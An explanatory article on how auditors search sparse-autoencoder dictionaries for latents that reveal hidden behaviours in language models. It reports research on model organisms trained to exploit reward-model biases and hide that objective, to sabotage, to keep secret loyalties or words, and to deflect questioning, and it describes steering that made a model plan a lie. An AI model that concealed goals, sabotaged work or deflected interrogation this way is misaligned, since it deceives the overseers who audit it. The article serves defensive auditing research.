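# How auditors find suspicious features among millions of sparse-autoencoder latents

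## What dictionary latents are and why auditors must search among them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". Many latents correspond to something recognisable, such as a city, a kind of programming error or gushing praise. Researchers who audit language models for hidden goals and habits are interested in latents because a model that conceals a habit in its answers may still have a latent that becomes active whenever the habit is at work. Finding that latent is hard because dictionaries hold anywhere from about sixteen thousand entries to more than thirty million, and almost none of them are relevant to the auditor's question.

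### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and activations read halfway up the stack contain the contributions of all the layers below.

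In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained their autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic. They chose this location partly to save compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

The individual numbers mean little by themselves. The working theory is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Because the model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, it uses many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their latents simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation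 above 0.3 with the latent.

An SAE has two halves. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the model's activations on one token, a vector of $D$ numbers, and $F$ for the number of latents in the dictionary. The encoder computes one number for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a vector of $D$ learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The outcome, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the latent's activation on that token. (The word does double duty in this field: the model has activations, and so does each latent.) When the number is above zero, researchers say that the latent fires. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from these numbers:

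$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, also learned, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned vector that stays the same for every token. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_1 \rVert + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_F \rVert\big)$$

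The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations of all the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the network could use every latent a little on every token, and the dictionary would be no easier to read than the raw numbers. Each activation is multiplied by $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, the length of the latent's direction, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activation and lengthening the direction to match.

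Other designs enforce sparsity differently. A Top-k dictionary limits the number of active latents through its activation function, so it needs no penalty (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the JumpReLU design for the Qwen3 models. This design learns a threshold for each latent, sets any activation below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. All of these designs give an auditor a short list of active latents for each token.

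On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent in Sonnet's dictionaries is one for that particular bridge. The next most active are latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. This list is easy to read because someone has already worked out what each latent stands for. The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so a latent comes out of training as an index number with some weights attached. A person, or a language model writing a short label, has to infer its meaning from the texts on which it fires.

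### How large the dictionaries are

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the same layer of Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

Open releases contain many more dictionaries, though each is smaller. *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. They cover every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Google DeepMind (2025) followed it with Gemma Scope 2, for all sizes of Gemma 3. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents.

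Suppose a person gave each latent one minute, worked 40 hours a week and took two weeks off a year.

| Model | Who trained the dictionary | Latents | Active per token (average or target) | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | He and colleagues | 16 thousand | 80 or 160 | 7 weeks |
| Qwen3-1.7B | He and colleagues | 65 thousand | 80 or 160 | 27 weeks |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google DeepMind | 1 million | 10 to 150 | 8 years |
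| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 4.2 million | under 300 | 35 years |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 33.6 million | under 300 | 280 years |

The last figure is somewhat too high, because about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so would take about a century to read, and all these times are for a single layer.

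Small dictionaries leave out many concepts. Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them even in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. Larger dictionaries also split concepts more finely. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A hidden behaviour may well depend on a rare or narrow concept, so the dictionaries most likely to contain the right latent are too large for anyone to read through.

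A search is feasible only because latent activations are sparse. Fewer than 300 of the 33.6 million latents are active on a typical token, so an auditor who picks one token can ignore more than 99.99% of the dictionary. Reading the active latents for that one token of one answer could still take up to five hours, at a minute each.

### Audits and planted behaviours

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, especially ones its developer did not intend, such as flattering users, faking good behaviour during training, or pursuing a hidden goal. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4 and notes that audits take a great deal of researchers' time and that, when an audit finds no problems, nobody can tell whether it missed something.

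Researchers address the second difficulty by training a target model to misbehave in a known way, then testing whether auditors who haven't been told about the behaviour can find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, reading transcripts produced by an automated agent, sorted all five correctly within two hours.

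In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess when asked.

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check whether an audit finds it, but Bricken and colleagues concede that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, so a tool that works on one kind of target may not work on another.

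Marks and colleagues built a target model in 2025 for the first auditing game with human teams, and it recurs throughout this literature. The model exploits errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. The first stage included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model and three found the hidden objective,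 according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, notes that only the team that failed lacked access to the training data, and that the others relied heavily on that access. Their success is therefore weak evidence about latents in particular, since the teams could also search the data and question the model. Auditing agents have since solved the same game in some of their runs.

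### What makes a latent suspicious

The most obvious reason to suspect a latent is its meaning. Sonnet's dictionaries contain latents for secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and treacherous turns, all of which an auditor will want to examine. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Any model trained on a broad sample of human writing should have a latent like the one for "treacherous turns". The texts that activate it most strongly concern companies that go back on their promises once a deal is done, and prosecutors who do the same after a confession.

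A latent can look suspicious and fire at a relevant moment but have no bearing on the behaviour being investigated. When researchers asked Sonnet questions about itself and removed the latents that also fired on a question about the weather, the remaining latents included ones for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts. A "harmful AI" latent may well fire while a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. Searching for latents by meaning will produce many such false leads.

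A latent can also deserve attention because of where it fires, whatever it seems to mean. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the reward-model-bias target on Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an SAE that other researchers had trained on the ordinary version of that model. In the ordinary model, latent 30277 fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor looking for deception who sorted latents by apparent topic would have missed it. In the target model, it fires where the model adds needless decimal places, recommends films nobody asked for, and urges the user to vote. The only connection between these habits is that the fictitious Oxford study lists them all, and the latent also fires on mentions of that study. The researchers ran no auditing game on the rebuilt model, though, and say they do not know whether finding this latent would have led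 a team to the answer.

Researchers can also test how a latent affects behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting the latent's direction while the model runs and observing what changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed activation, Sonnet used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. This is good evidence that the latent is related to secrecy, but much weaker evidence about Sonnet, because the latent is not normally that active.

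Switching a latent off shows how much it affects the model's answer, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know than how active it is. Rankings by effect and by activity often disagree. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the top five by effect but 70th by activity.

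### The search as a sequence

An auditor usually begins a search through latents by choosing which conversations to run through the target model, which layer's activations to read, and whether to look at every token or only some, such as those the model writes as the assistant. If the behaviour does not occur in the chosen conversations, the relevant latent may never fire. The choice of layer can matter just as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier work found a latent for reward-model bias just before the midpoint of the target model and none at later layers.

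Auditors next rank the latents that did fire and keep a manageable number. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with planted behaviours, ranks them either by activation or by how much the activation rose compared with the model before it learned the behaviour. Either way, it keeps the top 150. At a minute per latent, reading takes two and a half hours instead of 280 years, but auditors miss any relevant latent ranked below the top 150.

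The auditor then reads either the passages on which each remaining latent fires most strongly or a label that summarises them, and tries to form a hypothesis. A useful hypothesis is a claim about what the model does, because a claim like "there is a latent about water" is hard to check. In one run that Bricken and colleagues describe, an auditing agent used its interpretability tool and guessed that the target model recommends bottled water too often, which anyone can check by talking to the model.

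That check is the last step, and it can use new prompts or steering. He and colleagues ran a whole search on a small scale. They took one harmful request and a refusal in response, kept only the assistant's tokens, ranked latents by how often and how strongly they fired there, and then steered with the selected latents to see whether the model would refuse. They already knew they were looking for refusal, whereas an auditor has to choose the texts without knowing what the behaviour is. If the test fails, the auditor also has to work out whether the hypothesis was wrong, the latent was a false lead, or the right latent was never selected.

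## Ranking latents by their activity on the assistant's turn

A latent's rank depends on which tokens the auditor reads and on how its activations there become a single number.

### Which tokens to read

A chat transcript reaches the model as one string, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Auditors usually start with the assistant's turn, because the model chooses what to write there, and anything that shapes the choice has to reach that turn's tokens at some layer. The latents that fire on the user's turn mostly reflect what the user wrote. If someone asks about poisons, latents for poison will fire whatever the model's motives are.

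The narrowest option is to measure latent activity only on the control token that opens the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole prompt but written nothing. The token is identical in every conversation, so any differences in latent activity there come from the text before it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this is a good place to look. The researchers trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once, on Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Of the latents that only the chat model used, 40% fired mainly on control tokens. The researchers then ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, except at the control tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. This closed roughly half of the gap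 between the two models' predictions over the first nine response tokens they measured. But the control tokens include those around the user's turn, so the result isn't specific to the opening of the assistant's turn.

Two studies of the reward-model-bias target point to that opening token more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that writes a description of the model's activations on one token. Its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias most often at this token, even on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" Sheshadri and colleagues summed each latent's activation on the same token across all prompts in one of their training datasets and read the 20 latents with the highest totals. These included latent 30277, which fires where the model acts on its biases.

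Every answer begins with the opening token, so many of the latents that fire there may concern answering in general, such as how long the reply should be or whether to refuse. The token also comes too early to reflect anything the model works out while writing.

Response tokens show the behaviour as it happens. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When the "smile" version gave its hints, a latent for that word fired strongly on several tokens. The researchers averaged each latent's activation over the response and examined the latents with the highest averages. For 35% of the models, the top latent pointed to the secret word in at least one of ten responses. The figure rose to 55% when they considered the top five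 latents. The word could usually be found without looking inside the model, since a second language model that only read the hints guessed it for 95% of the models.

An auditor can also average each latent's activation over the whole conversation, which captures anything the model inferred from the user's messages. But this dilutes latents that are active only on the reply. If a latent averages 1 on a 200-token reply and 0 on the other 1,800 tokens, its average over the whole conversation is 0.1, and latents for the user's topic will easily outrank it.

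### Turning activations into one score

Write $S$ for the chosen set of tokens, $|S|$ for their number, and $f_i(t)$ for the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$. The three simplest scores are the maximum, the mean and the frequency:

$$\mathrm{max}_i = \max_{t \in S} f_i(t) \qquad \mathrm{mean}_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} f_i(t) \qquad \mathrm{freq}_i = \frac{\#\{t \in S : f_i(t) > 0\}}{|S|}$$

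Suppose one latent fires at 20 on a single token of a 200-token response, and another fires at 1 on every token. Ranking by maximum activation puts the first latent ahead, 20 to 1. Ranking by mean activation puts the second ahead, 1 to 0.1, and so does ranking by frequency, 100% to 0.5%. The maximum is therefore better for finding a behaviour that shows up in one phrase, while the mean and the frequency are better for finding one that affects the whole response. The maximum can also rank a latent highly because of a single stray activation.

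All three scores favour latents that are active in every conversation. One remedy is to compare two sets of transcripts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in the behaviour of interest. The plain difference between the two means favours latents with large activations, so researchers often divide it by the latent's typical spread. The result is known as Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_i^A - \mathrm{mean}_i^B}{s_i}$$

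Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the latent's scores, pooled over both sets. The comparison works best when the sets differ in little else. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, one latent peaks at 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?", which suggests that it responds more to questions about the model itself than to fear. The two sets can also come from the same model before and after a stage of training, a comparison developers use in their own audits.

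Without a second set of transcripts, an auditor can discount latents that are common in ordinary text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, took the idea from TF-IDF, a formula from document search that counts how often a word appears in a document and gives less weight to words, such as "the", that appear in most documents. Their score is

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} f_i(t)\right) \cdot \log\frac{1}{\rho_i}$$

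where $\rho_i$ is the latent's background frequency, the share of tokens in a large general corpus on which it fires.

Suppose one latent has a mean activation of 8 on the chosen tokens and fires on half of all tokens in the corpus. Its score, using natural logarithms, is $8 \times \log 2$, or about 5.5. A second latent has a mean activation of only 3 but fires on one token in 10,000, so it scores $3 \times \log 10{,}000$, or about 27.6. The first latent ranks higher by raw activation, but the second's discounted score is five times as high. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee a higher rank, since the two scores would be about equal if the rare latent's mean activation were 0.6.

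The discount could push a common latent down the list even if a behaviour works through it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and does not treat them as mere noise. At a frequency of 10%, the formula gives a latent a quarter of the weight it would have at one token in 10,000. Latent 30277 would lose some weight because it also fires on technical and scientific text in the ordinary model.

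The scores also depend on the corpus used to measure background frequencies. Cywiński and colleagues used two million tokens of web text for their Llama model. Chat control tokens rarely occur in web text, so a latent that fires at the start of every reply could count as extremely rare. An auditor who reads the opening token would get a better background from the same token in ordinary conversations. A latent that never fires in the corpus would get an infinite score unless the auditor sets a floor for $\rho_i$.

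Whichever score they use, auditors have to choose how many of the top-ranked latents to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues read 20 latents, AuditBench uses 50, and *The Model Organism Lottery* keeps 150. Cywiński and colleagues used 50 to look for a secret word and 200 to look for what a model assumed about its user. No study has settled the right number, which presumably depends on how well the score fits the behaviour.

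### Latents that separate concealment from confession

The rebuilt reward-model-bias target comes with a dataset of 3,573 prompts, each paired with one response that conceals the model's objective and one that confesses it. The target's makers used these pairs to train it to conceal the objective. Hoffend, an independent researcher, later used the pairs to look for latents that distinguish the two kinds of response, and followed up that analysis in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*.

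In that earlier analysis, Hoffend gave the model the text of each final response without the prompt, averaged the layer-50 activations over its tokens and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents. Hoffend then used a t-test to compare each latent's mean in the two groups. With so many tests, about 3,300 latents could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hoffend therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and accepted only p-values below about 0.00000076. Forty-three latents passed, all more active during concealment. The exact count may be wrong, because one of the five latents Hoffend lists as passing has a p-value of 0.0000045, above the threshold.

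The pattern recurred in a separate release of the dataset, but not in a different set of 57,000 examples that contrasts answers that exploit the biases with answers that don't. The latents therefore seem to respond to something about concealing rather than to just any difference between a preferred and a rejected answer.

When Hoffend pooled the whole conversation instead of the response alone, the signal disappeared. Dilution is one reason, but the choice of statistical test may have made it worse. The two responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so including the prompt adds much more variation within the groups than difference between them. Hoffend used a test for independent groups, which counts that variation as noise. A paired test would have removed most of it, and the follow-up acknowledges that paired tests would have been more appropriate. The result is a good reason to analyze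 responses separately, but it doesn't prove that whole conversations contain no usable signal.

Hoffend also averaged the model's activations before applying the SAE, which can erase brief signals. If the encoder's value for a latent, before ReLU, is 10 on one token and −1 on 99 others, averaging first gives −0.89, which ReLU turns into zero. Applying the SAE to each token and then averaging gives 0.1. A latent that fires on one telling phrase could therefore disappear, and the 43 latents that remained probably have a diffuse effect over the whole response.

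Hoffend then fed the same responses to the original Llama model and, in the follow-up, to versions of the target saved after each stage of its training. The table gives the difference in mean activation, concealment minus confession, for four latents. The first three are among the 43, and the last missed the threshold but recurred across runs.

| Latent | Original model | After documents about the biases | After training to exploit them | After training to conceal |
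|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Latent 53054 tends to fire on responses that open with praise, such as "That's an excellent question", and then change the subject. Latent 6725 fires on stock phrases about being an AI language model. Both differences increase sharply after the last stage, and Hoffend concludes that training against interrogation taught the model to deflect. Yet the original model, which nobody trained to conceal anything, already shows half of the final difference for latent 53054. That half must come from the wording of the responses, which an auditor could notice by reading them.

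Latent 33404 looks more like a product of training, since the original model shows no difference. But the difference is largest after the first stage, before the model had learned either to exploit the biases or to hide them. Hoffend suggests that it reflects a crude early form of hiding, but it could equally reflect some other contrast between the two sets of texts that the documents made salient. Hoffend ran no steering tests on these latents, so their role in the model's behaviour is unknown.

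The design also relies on thousands of confessions from the target model, which auditors rarely have. An auditor who had them would already know the model's secret. The 43 latents show that concealment can leave a statistical trace in response tokens, but an auditor would have to find that trace without the confessions, for example by comparing evasive answers with straightforward answers to similar questions.

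### How far to trust the top-ranked latent

Correcting for multiple tests limits the number of latents that pass by luck, but it does not guarantee that the top-ranked latent will stay at the top. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, checked this on GPT-2 small, an old and very small model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It failed on 61 of 300 prompts. For each of 24,576 latents, the researchers averaged the activation over the last three tokens of the prompt and compared failures with successes using Cohen's $d$.

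After Holm's correction for multiple tests, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, 146 latents remained significant. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest to be below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The strongest latent, 17,491, had a $d$ of 2.93 and fired on 42 of the failures but only 3 of the 239 successes.

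Latent 17,491 turned out to detect the word "keys". The object changing hands was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of them. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left those prompts out, only 5 latents passed the correction, partly because fewer failures remained. Most of the original 146 had evidently been detecting "keys" too. Removing latent 17,491 from the model's activations did not improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

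Moghadasi and Ghaderi then compared five random seeds, which changed the prompts but not the SAE. The model kept failing on "the keys", at rates between 75% and 93%. Latent 17,491 came first only in the original run. In the four new runs, latent 7,536 came first twice, and latents 10,960 and 19,149 once each.

The ranking is more stable than these changes suggest. The ten strongest latents in the original run had values of $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93, so a new sample of prompts could easily reorder them. All three latents that later came first had been in the original top five, so an auditor who read those five would have seen them all. An auditor who read only the first latent would have given a different account depending on the seed.

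An auditor should therefore draw the prompts more than once, note which latents repeatedly appear on the shortlist, and ask what they have in common. GPT-2 small is not a chat model and has no assistant's turn, so the rate of one in five does not apply to audits. The near-ties probably occur in audits too, because large dictionaries split concepts finely. The check also leaves out the variation from retraining the SAE, which would change the dictionary itself.

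### When the motive is not active where the auditor looks

Every ranking of this kind depends on the hidden motive being active on the tokens the auditor reads. In their second study, Cywiński and colleagues tested their TF-IDF-style score on three kinds of secret, and for two of them they didn't look at the assistant's turn.

The first secret was a word, as before. The second was an encoded instruction in the user's message that the model followed but refused to decode. The third was the user's gender, which the model had inferred in training and denied knowing. A small language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without descriptions of the top-ranked latents. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the instruction, it gives the similarity, from 0 to 100, between the true instruction and the best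 of five guesses.

| Secret | Tokens read | Ordinary prompts, without → with latents | Direct questions, without → with latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Control tokens opening the assistant's turn | 42 → 62 | 1 → 1 |
| Encoded instruction | The encoded text in the user's message | 24 → 20 | 13 → 26 |
| User's gender | "I", "my" and similar words in the user's message | 52 → 85 | 50 → 87 |

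The latents helped most with the user's gender, where the relevant tokens were in the user's turn. The researchers had guessed that a model would store its inferences about users at the words they use to refer to themselves. An auditor who read only the assistant's turn might have missed these inferences, although the study did not compare the two locations.

The choice of prompt mattered most for the secret word. When the user asked for a hint, the latents raised the auditor's success from 42% to 62%. When the user demanded the word outright, the latents made almost no difference. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse a direct demand without internally representing the word. Asking directly for a secret may therefore be one of the worst ways to activate its latent. Prompts that require the model to use the secret are more promising, but auditors need some idea of what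 the secret is to choose them.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make this kind of search look easier than it is. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the secret-word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and methods that read activations did unrealistically well on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much ordinary chat and retrained the models, and the figures in the table come from these retrained models.

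An auditor can also miss the motive by reading the wrong layer. Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 for the secret word and layer 23 for the user's gender, although both models were versions of Gemma 2 9B. They found these layers by experiment, which requires already knowing the secret. For the encoded instruction, they used layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B because it was the only layer with a public SAE. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the reward-model-bias target at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their tool often described individual biases but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor reading only that layer would have found the odd habits but not the motive behind them.

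Rare triggers are even harder to catch. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who samples 1,000 has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Even if the trigger appears once, averaging over the sample divides the latent's activation by 1,000. Taking the maximum activation would preserve it, which is a reason to compute more than one score.

The same problem can arise within a single response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each transcript to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. In a blackmail scenario, this method detected suspicion less often than the model's written remarks did, because the remarks took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the tokens next to the remarks showed no sign of suspicion. If a signal occupied 20 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 would miss it about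 four times in five.

Small changes in wording can also deactivate a latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that are active on a simple prompt but turn off when a compatible adjective is added. Some of these losses are unavoidable with a Top-k dictionary, because it keeps a fixed number of latents active and each newly active latent displaces another. Running each question in several phrasings gives the relevant latent more chances to activate.

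Finally, the dictionary may have no latent for the motive behind a model's behavior. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an SAE trained on generic data, the agents found latents for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. Even a good ranking can then only put the chocolate latent near the top, and the auditor has to work out from the texts that activate it why a model would be biased toward chocolate.

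## Reading a latent through the texts that activate it most

To learn what a shortlisted latent represents, auditors read the passages that activate it most strongly in a large collection of ordinary text, such as web pages or chat logs. A program gathers these passages in advance, with one page for each latent.

### Building a latent's page

The program starts with a corpus of text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used 2 million tokens, which for some dictionaries came from the Pile, a public corpus that combines many smaller collections. The program cuts the corpus into sequences (128 tokens long in that paper), runs the language model on each one, and passes the activations at the chosen layer through the SAE. It then stores every latent activation above zero with its position in the text. Storage stays manageable because few latents are active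 on each token. With a million latents and 107 active per token, 2 million tokens produce about 214 million activations to store instead of 2 trillion. That averages roughly 200 per latent, though rare latents may have only a handful.

Next, the program sorts each latent's activations and cuts out the text around the highest ones. Tian and colleagues kept ten tokens on either side of the token where the latent fired. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the 20 texts that activated a latent most strongly, and shaded each token from white to orange according to how strongly the latent fired on it. Without the shading, a reader couldn't tell whether a latent that fires on a passage about a trial is responding to the word "court", the defendant's name or a comma.

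Better pages also show passages that activate the latent less strongly. One method divides the range between zero and the latent's maximum activation into bands and samples a few passages from each. Tian and colleagues took the ten strongest examples and drew five more at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

Finally, the program lists the output tokens that the latent promotes. In its last step, a language model compares its activations with a vector $\mathbf{u}_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more likely to come next. The program compares the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the same vectors and lists the tokens with the highest cosine similarity:

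$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_v, \mathbf{d}_i) = \frac{\mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_v \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert}$$

The logit lens lists the output tokens that a latent most directly promotes. It leaves out whatever the later layers do, so the list is only a rough guide for a latent in the model's middle layers.

Many of these pages are public. The website Neuronpedia lets visitors search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Its pages show the passages that activate a latent most strongly, the tokens it promotes and how its activations are distributed. Visitors can also type in new text to see whether the latent fires.

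### A villain in GPT-4o

A latent from OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how to read such a page. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates why a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated topics. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer and ranked the latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning. This latent, #10, had the tenth-largest rise.

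On web text, the passages that activate latent #10 most strongly are mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The tokens it promotes include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", alongside strays such as "allot". Both suggest at first that the latent detects violent or abusive words. However, many of the latents that the study examined activate on tokens with no obvious connection to their concept, and seem to track something that holds across a long stretch of text. An auditor who saw that pattern in latent #10 would start to doubt that single words triggered it.

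On a second corpus, a public collection of real chats, latent #10 fires most strongly on jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions), on the answers to successful ones, and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. Jailbreaks often tell the model to play a character with no scruples, so a better hypothesis is that the latent represents a kind of character, regardless of who is speaking.

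If this hypothesis is right, the latent should activate more on jailbreaks that assign the model a new persona than on other kinds, such as those that present a harmful request as historical research. The researchers collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones and used another model to identify the persona jailbreaks. A random persona jailbreak had a higher peak activation than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with the latent, its answers resembled a cartoon villain's. For example, its answer to a prompt offering a single wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. The researchers named the latent "toxic persona".

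From the page, an auditor can hypothesize that the fine-tuned model has begun to answer as a villain would, and so should give harmful answers on topics far from its training data. Anyone can check this by asking the model open-ended questions. Steering also showed that the explanation has limits, since activating the latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. However, the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved, and they chose this latent partly because steering with it made the misbehaviour worse. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the latent among many others.

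Auditors can also narrow down a hypothesis by writing their own texts. Templeton and colleagues noticed a latent that fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python function. It wasn't specific to Python, because it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, and they concluded that it represents errors in code. Each step needed only a few short texts, and the first example alone wouldn't have justified any of these conclusions.

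### What the strongest examples hide

If a latent fires on 100,000 tokens of the corpus, a page with its 20 strongest passages covers 0.02% of its activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared human and automated explanations of latents in a small Gemma model. They report that the strongest activations often look clean, while the lower ranges, which contain more than 98% of all activations, look different and much noisier.

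Some of that noise is harmless. The strongest activations of Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent are nearly all references to the bridge, and weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A stranger case is a latent for transit infrastructure that fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. To measure the drift, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts for each of four latents matched the proposed meaning. The match was very good at high activations and got worse as activations weakened. The researchers are not too worried, because the largest activations influence the model most and very weak ones probably mean little.

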